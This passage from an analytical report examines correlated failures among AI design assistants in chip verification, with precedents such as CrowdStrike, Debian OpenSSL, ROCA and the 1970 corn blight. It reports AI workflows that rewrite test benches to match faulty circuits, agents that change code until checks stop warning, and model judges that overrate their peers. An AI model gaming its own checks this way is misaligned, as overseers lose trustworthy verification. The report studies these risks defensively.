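Difficulty also depends on who is answering. Item response theory estimates which problems are hard for the models tested, but *EstRTL*, a study of circuit code, suggested that some of these may be easy for an engineer. If an industry has models write its first drafts instead of engineers, it becomes more prone to errors on the cases that are hard for models, whichever vendors it buys from.

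Chen measured the extreme case, in which every available model fails. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of competition mathematics problems and the same 7.9% of programming tasks. Voting, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, would also have failed on those problems. The mathematics figure rests on only 17 of 330 problems, and newer models are much better at mathematics, so the exact rate matters less than how poorly the usual statistics predicted it. From the correlations between pairs of models, Chen calculated that all 67 should fail together on about 2.1% of the mathematics problems, but the actual rate was about two and a half times as high.

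A small example shows why pairs can mislead. Suppose three models answer four questions, and the models fail in one of two patterns.

| Question | Pattern A: models that fail | Pattern B: models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| 2 | 1 only | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 2 only | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 only | 2 and 3 |

In both patterns, each model fails on two questions and each pair of models fails together on exactly one, so every pairwise statistic is identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in pattern A and on none in pattern B. An analyst who wants to know how often a whole industry will fail at once has to count the cases where all the models fail.

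### Capable models in a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied models that act rather than answer questions. They described 64 financial market situations to seven models and recorded how much each would buy or sell. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value, so the researchers removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value explained. They then measured how similar the remaining behaviour was for each pair of models.

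Ross and colleagues report that more capable models behaved more alike, and that whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Two capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from one company. The researchers conclude that adding providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

The result for capability is fairly strong, but the result for companies is not. The study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and used seven in this analysis, so probably only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is too few to show much. Weak models may also behave more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model, whoever made it.

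In a second experiment, the models traded in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, prices came closer to the true value as more of them took part. Their similarity did no harm because they were all right. Every trader then received commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When only models traded, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

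Zinner found a similar effect with instructions. When all the models received severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became 4.3 times as common, although milder shared errors had little clear effect. Chip designers face a comparable risk from shared guidance such as TSMC's AI Design Kit, because a second vendor's agent would follow the same kit.

### The floor under an average

Ross and colleagues explain the limit on diversification with a formula that also applies to investment portfolios. Suppose N errors each have variance V, and each pair has a correlation of r. The sum of the errors contains N variances of size V and N × (N − 1) covariances of size r × V. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average:

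V × (r + (1 − r)/N)

The term (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero as N grows, but r remains. The table shows the number by which V is multiplied.

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.48 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

With r = 0.3, adding a second model removes 35% of a single model's variance, and adding eight more removes another 28%. At least 30% remains however many models are added. In the market study, one model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies an r of about 0.48. Spiro's forecasting models had an r of 0.77, so averaging all three would have removed only about 15% of the variance.

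Dividing 1 by the factor gives the equivalent number of independent models. Ten models with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more models with the same r never raises that number above about 3.3.

For an industry, N can be the number of firms, and each firm's error can be 1 if its design is defective and 0 if it is sound. The average error is then the fraction of firms with a defect. If each of ten firms has a 1% chance of a defect, the expected fraction is 1% regardless of r, the correlation between firms' errors. The standard deviation of the fraction is about 3 percentage points if the firms are independent and about 6 if r is 0.3.

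The formula covers averages, but a firm often needs a yes-or-no answer. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) proved in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, under a standard statistical model of correlated errors, the error rate for yes-or-no answers also has a floor. If each model is right 80% of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.5, even the best combination of unlimited models is wrong about 12% of the time.

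### Testing candidate models for overlap

A different vendor name is weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). A buyer therefore has to measure the overlap between the two assistants, and the paper recommends measuring it again whenever a model changes.

The best test material is the firm's own past work, particularly blocks in which engineers found real faults, because public benchmarks may be in the models' training data. The firm needs a few hundred tasks with known answers and a written rule for what counts as a failure, fixed before the test because the scoring method can change the result. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average correlation between different companies' models on 41 difficult document questions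 was 0.43 under one scoring method and 0.21 under another.

Suppose a firm already uses model A, which fails 20 of 200 tasks, and is considering B or C as a second model.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed | 16 | 24 |
| Failures shared with model A | 14 | 8 |
| Shared failures expected by chance | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Model A's failures that this model gets right | 6 | 12 |

B is more accurate than C, but C would be the better partner for A because it solves twice as many of the tasks that A fails. Turkmen and colleagues proved that choosing the most accurate models is always best if their errors are independent. When errors correlate, a less accurate model may add more, so they suggest adding models one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributes the most new information. C's advantage depends on someone recognizing which answer is right when A and C disagree.

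Two extra checks make the table easier to interpret. Running A a second time shows how many of its failures recur without a change of vendor. If the second run repeats 15 of A's original 20 failures and B shares 14 of them, B adds little more independence than running A again. Having an engineer attempt the tasks that all the models failed separates the truly hard tasks from weaknesses the models share. Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to decide in advance how much agreement to attribute to difficulty, and to check whether their conclusion holds under a different choice.

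The difference between 14 and 8 shared failures out of 20 could easily be luck, so a buyer should test the models on several times as many tasks before paying more for C. Even if two models never fail together in 200 tasks, their true rate of shared failure could still be as high as 1.5%.

An easier first screen doesn't require knowing the right answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies to everyday chat prompts from 38 models and measured how much smaller two models' replies became when a compression program processed them together. Replies from models that write similarly compress well together. Pairs that compressed badly together also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen with this measure gave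 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. A buyer can use this screen to shorten the list of candidates but should expect a gain of about that size.

Choosing a different type of model may add more independence than choosing a different company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but at only 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. The open judges were less accurate, so the buyer would have to weigh their extra errors against the added independence.

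The same test can also show how exposed a firm is to an industry-wide fault. The firm can include the models its competitors most probably use, even if it doesn't plan to buy them. If those models fail on the same tasks as its own, the firm's products are likely to share defects with its competitors' products, even though the companies' dependency maps list different vendors.

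## Judging whether existing checks would catch a shared fault

If two firms' assistants make the same mistake, it reaches customers only if it gets past both firms' checks. Chip engineers have good reason to expect the checks to catch it, because any design an agent proposes still has to pass conventional programs that apply fixed rules and that engineers have relied on for years. Benjamin Prautsch of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, told Semiconductor Engineering that the market sees verification tools as "golden tools". The same publication's *Agentic AI* calls AI in verification arguably much less risky than AI in design, because several levels of testing follow. The chipmaker Infineon, for example, simulates a product first and then tests prototypes under varied conditions.

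The argument that existing checks would catch a shared fault is strong for some faults. If an agent puts two wires too close together, a rule checker will flag them whichever model was responsible. The argument is weaker when the circuit does the wrong thing, because conventional tools compare a design with a reference, such as a list of expected outputs, that an assistant may also have written.

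| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The circuit gives the expected outputs for the inputs tried | Other inputs, and outputs that nobody compared |
| Formal verification | A stated property holds for every possible input | Anything that nobody stated as a property |
| Timing signoff | Signals arrive in time along the paths analysed | Whether the circuit does the right job, and any path an engineer excluded |
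| Layout signoff | The layout obeys the factory's rules and matches the circuit | Whether the circuit does the right job |
| Prototype testing | The design runs real software for long periods | Rare events and, on an FPGA, the physical behaviour of the final chip |

### What the checks miss

In a commercial test bench, the scoreboard compares the circuit's outputs with the predictions of a reference model. Its checks can have large gaps. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) studied four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. One block produces pulses of adjustable length, which can dim a light or set a motor's speed. Its scoreboard checks only the pulses that repeat at the predicted interval, so the tests still pass if a bug changes that interval.

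The researchers used an AI tool to plant 564 small bugs in the four blocks, and 241 of them passed every test. Many of these were duplicates, had no effect or never came into play during the tests, but 68 changed the circuit's behaviour during the tests and went undetected. The researchers confirmed that at least 41 of the 68 broke a documented requirement. In practice, fewer bugs may get through, because the researchers ran each test with only one set of random inputs and left out some of the project's shared tests. But firms that reuse an open block together with its test bench all get the same gaps in testing.

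Formal verification is much stronger, because it covers every input sequence the circuit can receive. Engineers write each property as an assertion, a statement that must always be true, and the tool either proves it or returns a counterexample. A proof can still be empty, because an assertion of the form "if A happens, then B follows" is automatically true if A can never happen. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, tested two AI systems on two designs and found that between a fifth and a third of the assertions were empty in this way. They also had a model write assertions from a deliberately vague description of a small adder. The tool proved all 15 assertions, but they covered only 16% of the design.

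Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path through the circuit, so it needs no test inputs, but it skips paths that an engineer has marked as never used. If an agent does the marking and marks the wrong path, the tool will miss a signal that arrives too late. Layout checks involve thousands of rules, and Chen and colleagues note that many are negotiable between manufacturer and customer, so a clean report may depend on which exceptions they agreed on.

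Prototypes run far more cycles than simulations. An FPGA-based system ran tens of trillions of cycles of an Nvidia design in days, according to *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI* (Knowles, 2026). But a manufactured chip running at 1 GHz completes ten trillion cycles in under three hours, so a fault that appears once a month in normal use could easily go undetected in prototype testing.

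### How one misreading passes every check

Suppose a specification for a safety controller includes the sentence "Open the relief valve once the pressure signal has been high for three clock cycles." The engineer who wrote it meant three cycles in a row, so that brief electrical noise would not open the valve. The assistant takes it to mean three cycles in total. It designs a counter that goes up by one in every high cycle, never resets when the signal drops, and opens the valve at three.

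The same assistant then writes three tests. The first two check that the valve opens if the signal stays high and stays shut if the signal stays low. The third checks that the valve opens if the signal is high, high, low and high again, because that follows from the assistant's reading. The assistant also writes an assertion that the valve is open whenever the counter has reached three.

All three tests pass, and between them they run every line of the circuit. The formal tool proves the assertion for every possible input. The timing and layout tools find nothing wrong either, since the counter is fast enough and the layout matches it. The third test even records the fault as correct behaviour:

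| Clock cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure signal | High | High | Low | High |
| Assistant's counter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Valve in the assistant's circuit | Shut | Shut | Shut | Open |
| Valve as the engineer intended | Shut | Shut | Shut | Shut |

In service, the controller would work until the third high reading, perhaps months later, and then open the valve unnecessarily. If the sentence came from a public standard, other firms' controllers could have the same fault.

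An engineer who knows why the rule exists could write a different assertion, shown here in SystemVerilog, the usual language for them:

`$rose(valve_open) |-> pressure && $past(pressure, 1) && $past(pressure, 2)`

It requires that whenever the valve opens, the pressure signal is high in that cycle and was high in the previous two. The formal tool would reject the circuit and could return the four cycles in the table as its counterexample. This assertion catches the fault because it uses only the signal and the valve, while the assistant's assertion uses the counter and so checks the circuit against the circuit's own design.

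A reference model would also catch the fault. Here it could be a short program that opens the valve only if the last three readings were all high. The test bench feeds random readings to the circuit and the program and compares the results. They agree at the third high reading only if the first three high readings came in a row. If high and low are equally likely, the chance of that is ½ × ½ = ¼, so about three random runs in four would expose the fault.

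These checks help only if the person who writes them does not repeat the misreading. A tired engineer might also read "three clock cycles" as a total, just as students in the missile experiment made the same mistakes as one another. The risk is greater when the checks are written from the code. Mali and Karfa gave a model an adder with a faulty carry rule and had it write assertions from the circuit code. Only 5 of the 14 assertions held on a correct adder, so a tool checking the other nine would have rejected it.

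Some automated workflows remove the mismatch between circuit and test that could reveal a misread requirement. In *PRO-V-R1* (2025), a language model decides after each failed test whether the circuit or the test bench is at fault. If it finds the test bench at fault, the system rewrites the test bench until it matches the circuit. This saves engineers from investigating false alarms, but a model that had misread the valve requirement would probably change the one correct test to match the faulty circuit.

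### How well AI-written tests find bugs

Most AI-written assertions are valid code, but they catch few bugs. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write assertions for 83 designs from their specifications, then planted 20 bugs in each design. Between 78% and 95% of each model's assertions were valid. But the assertions from a single run caught only 5 to 12% of the bugs, and the best model caught at most 18.5% with three runs merged. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

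In another test, giving a model the faulty circuit along with the specification helped on some designs, because the model could detect where the two differed. On some larger designs it made the results considerably worse, apparently because the model followed the faulty code instead of the specification.

A language model does better as an extra check on someone else's work. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the documentation and a recording of the circuit's signals, but not the code. It detected the effect of the planted bug in 55 of 68 cases. It then wrote assertions about what it had found, and the formal tool confirmed 41 of the bugs. Assertions written from the documentation and a list of signal names caught only 11. On the original circuits, the model reported only real conflicts between OpenTitan's documentation and its code.

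Even so, 86 of the 167 assertions were wrong for the original design. The researchers could discard those because they had a correct circuit to compare with. A real project has no such reference, so an engineer must judge each failure.

The planted bugs may also make Opus look like a more independent checker than it would be in practice. GPT-4o-mini, another company's model, wrote them, so they may not be the mistakes that Opus tends to make. If Opus had written the circuit and misread the documentation, it could have misread it again when checking the circuit.

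Tests for ordinary software have similar weaknesses. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies of AI-written expected results. Weak or missing assertions came up in 38, and assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour came up in 11. Researchers may just report one problem more often than the other, but weak assertions are more dangerous because they let faults through without an alarm. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) found that AI-written tests missed faults where the requirement left something unstated, as in the valve example.

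### How many chips work the first time

Many faults already get past the checks that engineers run before manufacture. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects, in a survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, said the first manufactured version was good enough for production, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical rate at about 30%, but the organisers changed how they recruit participants in 2024, so the comparison with that year is the safest. The sample was also small. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that it included 320 people on chip projects, a large share of whom worked on processors and AI accelerators.

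Faults in logic and function are a major reason for making a new version. Other reasons involve firmware, power, clocks, timing, safety and security. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, citing the 2024 survey, said that 70% of new versions followed design errors due to specification changes. Schirrmeister took this to mean that somebody had misunderstood the specification. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that even if every block passes its checks, the product can still fail when hardware and software are combined.

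In most of the other 95% of cases, engineers found the fault in the first silicon, before customers received the chips, and paid for another version. Some large chipmakers budget for as many as four versions. Testing real chips therefore catches much of what earlier checks miss. Faults that reach products in use would be better evidence, and the survey reports that these have risen for FPGAs.

The figures also don't show that AI is to blame. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants use AI in verification beyond trials, with test generation among the main uses. Only 9.0% call it broadly integrated, and the survey counts older machine learning as AI. Harry Foster, who leads verification work at Siemens, warns against any single explanation because designs have also become more complicated.

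### Using one model to review another

A firm that can't afford enough human reviewers may ask a second model to check the first one's work. Kim and colleagues tested this in the same study that measured how often models share wrong answers. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and graded the other models against its answers. A wrong answer therefore counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

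A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly.

| Result | Questions | Marked right by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 55 | 55 |
| Only the judge is right | 25 | 0 |
| Only the weaker model is right | 5 | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 9, if they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time |
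| Total | 100 | 64 |

The judge gives the weaker model 64 when its true score is 60. If the two models chose at random among three wrong options on the 15 questions they both get wrong, they would match on 5 and the judge's score would be correct. The extra 4 points come entirely from the models choosing the same wrong answer more often than chance.

In the real data, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more when they came from its own company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge cannot credit a right answer to a question it got wrong. A chip firm may therefore get the most flattering report from a reviewer made by the assistant's own vendor. The researchers recommend checking each pair of models against known answers before trusting the scores.

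Reviewing code differs from marking multiple-choice questions, and newer studies disagree about whether reviewers are more likely to approve faulty code or reject correct code. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether programs had a required property, such as never overflowing. The models wrongly approved programs 1,069 times and wrongly rejected them 148 times. In 27% of the wrong approvals, the model had noticed the cause of the bug and then explained it away.

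Reviewers of circuit code were much stricter in RTLReview-Bench, a test described in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). Twelve models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty Verilog modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The low miss rates are encouraging, but engineers would soon stop reading reports from a reviewer that rejects half of all good designs.

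Studies suggest that reviewing in a new session matters at least as much as using a different model. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports that an agent working from the specification in a new session caught more of 46 planted faults than the programming agent's own tests did. Using another company's model for this check caught no more. For *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude. One review by Claude in a new session plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models.

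### What safety standards require of a tool

In aviation, carmaking and industrial safety, engineers may have to qualify a tool, however popular it is, which means collecting evidence that it is reliable enough for one particular job. All three fields require much less evidence if somebody checks the tool's output.

| Standard | How it sorts tools | If the output is properly checked | If it is not |
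|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330, used with the aviation software standard DO-178C | Five levels, based on whether the tool could insert an error or only miss one, and on how critical the software is | No qualification | From tests of the tool against its requirements up to evidence close to that for the flight software itself |
| ISO 26262, for cars | Three confidence levels, based on whether the tool could cause or miss an error and how likely engineers are to notice | Usually the lowest level, with no qualification | Validation of the tool, a review of how its maker developed it, or a record of successful use |
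| IEC 61508, for industrial safety | Three classes: tools that cannot affect the program, tools that test it and tools that help produce it | Checks can make up for missing evidence about the tool | For tools that help produce the program, evidence that the tool meets its own specification |

These rules are hard to apply to language models. An engineer can test a compiler by comparing its output with the definition of the programming language, but nobody can write down the correct response to every request a design assistant might receive. The vendor may also change the model next month. It is therefore more practical to leave the assistant unqualified and check everything it produces.

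Under ISO 26262, a firm that avoids qualifying a tool has to argue that its checks would very probably catch the tool's errors. That argument is hard to defend if the assistant also wrote the tests, even if the simulator that runs them is certified. Each firm also makes the argument for its own project, so the process gives nobody a reason to ask how many competitors rely on the same assistant. Vendors sell ready-made qualification kits for conventional tools. These kits save a lot of work, but they can lead several firms to accept the same evidence with the same gap.

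Regulators have focused on AI inside the finished product. A November 2025 proposal from the EU's aviation safety agency is mainly about systems that use AI in operation, and the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is about AI in vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, has a category for AI used only during development, but it is a technical report that offers guidance and sets no requirements. So a firm that uses an AI assistant to write braking or flight software in 2026 has to fit the assistant into the older rules for tools.

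### Questions to ask about a check

Older rules on independent testing are also useful here. IEEE 1012, a verification standard, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, and Sion and April adapt all three to AI agents. An engineer can turn these ideas into seven questions about a particular check.

1. **Where did the expected answer come from?** It should come from the requirement, a public standard or a measurement. If someone copied it from the circuit's own output, the check can detect later changes but not an original mistake.
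2. **Had the author of the check already seen the design?** Someone who has read the code, or the assistant's explanation of it, can pick up the same misreading. It is safer to write the main tests and assertions first.
3. **Does the same model appear on both sides?** The dependency map should list the model behind the tests, the reviewer and any program that decides whether a failure is genuine.
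4. **Who can change the check after it fails?** If the design agent can edit the test bench, a pass may mean only that it edited the test. A person should approve any change to an expected result.
5. **Does the check reject a wrong design?** Engineers can plant bugs to find out. They should include plausible misreadings, such as the counter that never resets, as well as random changes to the code.
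6. **Who benefits if the check passes?** A verification team that reports to the manager responsible for the tape-out date is not fully independent, whichever tools it uses.
7. **Do competitors rely on the same check?** If ten firms compare their processors with one public simulator, each firm's check may be independent of its own design team. But a mistake in the simulator could let the same fault through at all ten.

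## Learning from software and crop monocultures

There is no confirmed case involving an AI assistant, so the best evidence on how a common-mode failure would unfold comes from older cases in which many firms or farmers relied on the same program, software library or strain of plant. These cases show how a flaw stays hidden, who finds it and how long repairs take. They can't show how often shared tools fail, because people mostly write about the ones that did. Even the trait behind the corn epidemic of 1970 had served American seed companies well for about twenty years.

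### Windows and the monoculture paper of 2003

The best-known warning about shared software is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), in which seven security experts argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk because one attack could work on nearly every computer. Firms had good reasons to choose Windows, because their staff knew it, most programs ran on it and other firms could open their files. But a month before the paper came out, the Blaster worm entered hundreds of thousands of Windows computers through a single flaw. Many owners had not installed the fix that Microsoft had published almost four weeks earlier. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry.

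Much of the response concerned motives. The publisher was a trade association already campaigning against Microsoft, and *The Microsoft Factor* (Avolio, 2003) describes the association's search for an independent expert to attend a meeting with the Department of Homeland Security about the paper. @stake, a security firm with Microsoft as a major client, fired Geer, according to CRN's *Security Guru*. *Monoculture on the Potomac* (Udell, 2003) agreed that the monoculture was a global risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". Three years later, *Revisiting the Software Monoculture* (Dash, 2006) recalled both praise and criticism, and eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* called the paper prescient in many ways because Microsoft had become such a large target.

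One practical objection to software diversity has held up. A firm with two operating systems has to keep up with two sets of fixes, and an attacker who needs only one way in can choose the weaker system. Firms mostly kept Windows, and Microsoft responded by getting fixes installed faster. In 2004 it released an update that turned on the firewall by default and pressed users to accept automatic fixes. Worms like Blaster became rarer, although WannaCry still hit more than 200,000 computers in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months before.

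The Windows case is mainly evidence that attackers gain more from a flaw in a popular product. A widely used design assistant would attract the same attention from them, as the attacks on LiteLLM already suggest. The case provides much less evidence about honest mistakes.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, not an attack, caused the global IT outage of 2024. Firms buy the company's software because it recognises new attacks quickly, and to make that possible the company automatically sends customers new detection rules.

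According to CrowdStrike's August 2024 analysis of the failure, a new type of rule could use 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The first rules of this type accepted any value in the last position, so the program never looked for it. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that did need the last value. The program read memory it should not have touched, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. The software that CrowdStrike used to check rules before release also assumed that 21 values would be available. The rule and its check shared a mistake, much like the relief-valve circuit and the tests that the same assistant wrote for it.

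CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. Many crashed machines could not start up far enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 97% of the company's Windows installations were running again within a week, but Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights in the meantime.

Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. It did so much damage because many of those machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. An AI design assistant used for a tiny share of all chip designs could be just as dangerous if its users made most of the chips for one kind of medical device.

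CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, so that a bad one reaches a small group of customers first. This works for a fault that crashes a computer within minutes. It would help less with a design assistant, because the first customers would probably not know their circuits were wrong before everyone else had the same version.

### Debian's weak keys

Debian is a free version of the Linux operating system, and several other versions, including Ubuntu, are based on it. Many of its programs make encryption keys with a library called OpenSSL. Sharing a well-known library is normally sensible, since encryption code is easy to get wrong.

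In September 2006 Debian deleted lines from its copy of OpenSSL because two code-checking tools, Valgrind and Purify, had flagged them for using memory before anything had been stored in it (Schneier, *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*). The deletion stopped the warnings but also cut off the random data from which OpenSSL makes keys. After that, a key depended only on the type of computer and the process ID, a small number that the operating system gives each running program. Heninger (2017), in *Random number generation done wrong*, counts 294,912 possible keys of each length. An attacker could generate the whole set in advance, within days at most, and look up the secret half of any key in the set.

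The Debian OpenSSL flaw lasted about twenty months. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug*, Finnie (2024) describes coming across it nearly a year before Debian announced it in May 2008, and not reporting it. By then the weak keys were in many different products. The Debian Wiki lists programs for remote login, private networks, email and anonymous browsing among them.

Debian's correction of the library did not replace the keys that people had already made. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, checked more than 50,000 web servers every day for about six months and found 751 with weak keys. Each owner had to make a new key and usually obtain a new certificate, a document that vouches for the key. At the end of the study, 30% of the servers that started with weak keys still had them. After an earlier OpenSSL flaw that needed only a software update, most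 of the owners who acted did so within two weeks. Some certificate authorities kept certifying weak keys long after the announcement. In 2013 other researchers found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 remote-login servers, and Finnie reports that attackers were still exploiting them in 2024.

A weak key stayed weak even if its owner moved it to a sound computer. A flawed circuit from a faulty assistant would likewise stay flawed as engineers copied it into later projects, and chips are much harder to replace than keys. Someone introduced the flaw behind the weak keys while trying to clear a checking tool's warnings, and design agents routinely work the same way, changing code until the tools report no errors.

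### The Infineon library, the closest parallel

In October 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw, usually known as ROCA, in a library for security chips from Infineon. Many companies had used the chips in their products, including identity cards, passports, login tokens and the security modules of laptops. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimate that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw, which dates from 2012 or earlier.

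The library made keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key starts with two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and their product N is public. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can forge the owner's signature. To find a prime, a chip normally tries random numbers until one passes a test, which is slow on a smartcard. Infineon's library probably saved time by building its candidates from a formula:

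p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The chip chose only k and a at random. The formula guarantees that none of the small primes in M divides p, which makes a candidate more likely to be prime, but it leaves few choices. For the shortest keys, each prime has 256 binary digits, and M fixes most of them. Together, k and a have only 99 free digits, 37 in k and 62 in a.

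Longer keys had the same weakness. Breaking a standard 2,048-bit key would take one processor core at most 100 years, or a thousand cores about five weeks. Ansper (2017), in a presentation on the Estonian case, estimated about 140 processor-years. A government or a well-funded criminal group could obtain that much computing power, whereas nobody had nearly enough to break a sound key of that length.

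The formula also made the library's keys easy to recognize. A large random prime divided by 11 can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. But 65537 leaves a remainder of 10, and its powers leave only 10 or 1, so every prime from the library leaves 10 or 1, and so does N. About one ordinary key in five would pass this test by luck, but repeating it with dozens of small primes makes a false match practically impossible. Attackers could therefore identify vulnerable keys in microseconds, and owners could check their own keys just as quickly with a tool the researchers published.

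The library was optional. According to Nemec and colleagues, product makers chose it because it had ready-made functions and protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its calculations. Those are good engineering reasons, and a careful firm would have been more likely to act on them. Many of the devices also had security certificates under demanding schemes, but Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form, without its source code.

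The people who found the flaw did not have the code either. They generated many keys on the cards, exported them and noticed that the remainders were unevenly spread. In a similar way, someone who can see designs from many firms, such as a chip manufacturer, could look for unusual patterns that no single firm would notice.

How the flaw was repaired depended on the product. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had already issued updates or guidance when the discoverers published their notice, CRoCS's *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*. Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards, which its citizens use to sign contracts and vote. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that the government blocked the cards on 3 November and began a state-wide replacement of their certificates. People could keep their cards because the same chip could also run elliptic-curve encryption, which the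 flaw did not affect. Officials found no evidence of identity theft.

This is the closest precedent for the risk from design assistants. One library carried the same defect into the products of many makers, where it passed their tests and outside certification and remained for at least five years. The comparison is imperfect because every copy of the library was the same, whereas an assistant writes somewhat different code each time. A flaw in an assistant would probably reach a smaller share of its users' products, and it would be harder to recognise from outside.

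### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two parent lines. They had to pay crews to pull the pollen-bearing tassels off every mother plant before it could fertilise itself. *Cytoplasmic sterility in corn* records that in the mid-1930s Paul Mangelsdorf, at the Texas Agricultural Experiment Station, found plants that could not make working pollen. The trait sits in the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits it only from its mother. A mother line with Texas cytoplasm needed no crews, and a gene from the father line restored pollen in the farmer's plants. Other sources of sterility existed, but Shike explains in *When the Corn Died* that the Texas one did not break down in hot weather.

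According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, 85 to 90% of American corn had Texas cytoplasm by 1970. The crop looked varied because companies sold many hybrids from many parent lines, but in the spring of 1970 Arthur Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that these hybrids differed only in their nuclear genes. A farmer who switched brands got different nuclear genes but the same cytoplasm. Similarly, a chip firm that replaces Synopsys's agent with Cadence's may still be using the same foundation model.

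Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had long been a minor nuisance in the United States. A new form, race T, made a toxin that devastated plants with Texas cytoplasm. It appeared in Florida in February 1970, covered much of the Gulf Coast by June, and reached Minnesota and Canada by late summer. Doyle (1985) writes in *Altered Harvest*, a warning about genetic engineering, that the fungus produced a new generation every ten days in the warm, wet weather and could destroy a field in that time. Shike says farmers drove from all over to see an Indiana field that stood out, 15 acres of a new Pioneer hybrid that the company had not yet converted to Texas cytoplasm.

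Most estimates put the national loss at 15 or 16% of the crop, though Shike gives 25%. Bauer reports that the harvest fell about 700 million bushels short of a July forecast of 4.8 billion, partly because of drought. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, values the loss at $1 billion, or at least $6 billion in 2015 dollars. Some southern states lost more than half their corn.

agro.biodiver.se's *Blight is right* (2012) reports a challenge to the importance of the epidemic. A crop scientist had shown colleagues a chart of yearly changes in American corn yields without the dates, and nobody could pick out 1970. Corn also loses about 12% to diseases in an ordinary year. That is a fair correction to accounts that treat 1970 as a national catastrophe. But the average hides how unevenly the damage fell, and the weather spared a large part of the crop. Hooker thought that without the dry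 spell in the western Corn Belt and good conditions in the north, the loss could have been greater.

### The warnings before 1970

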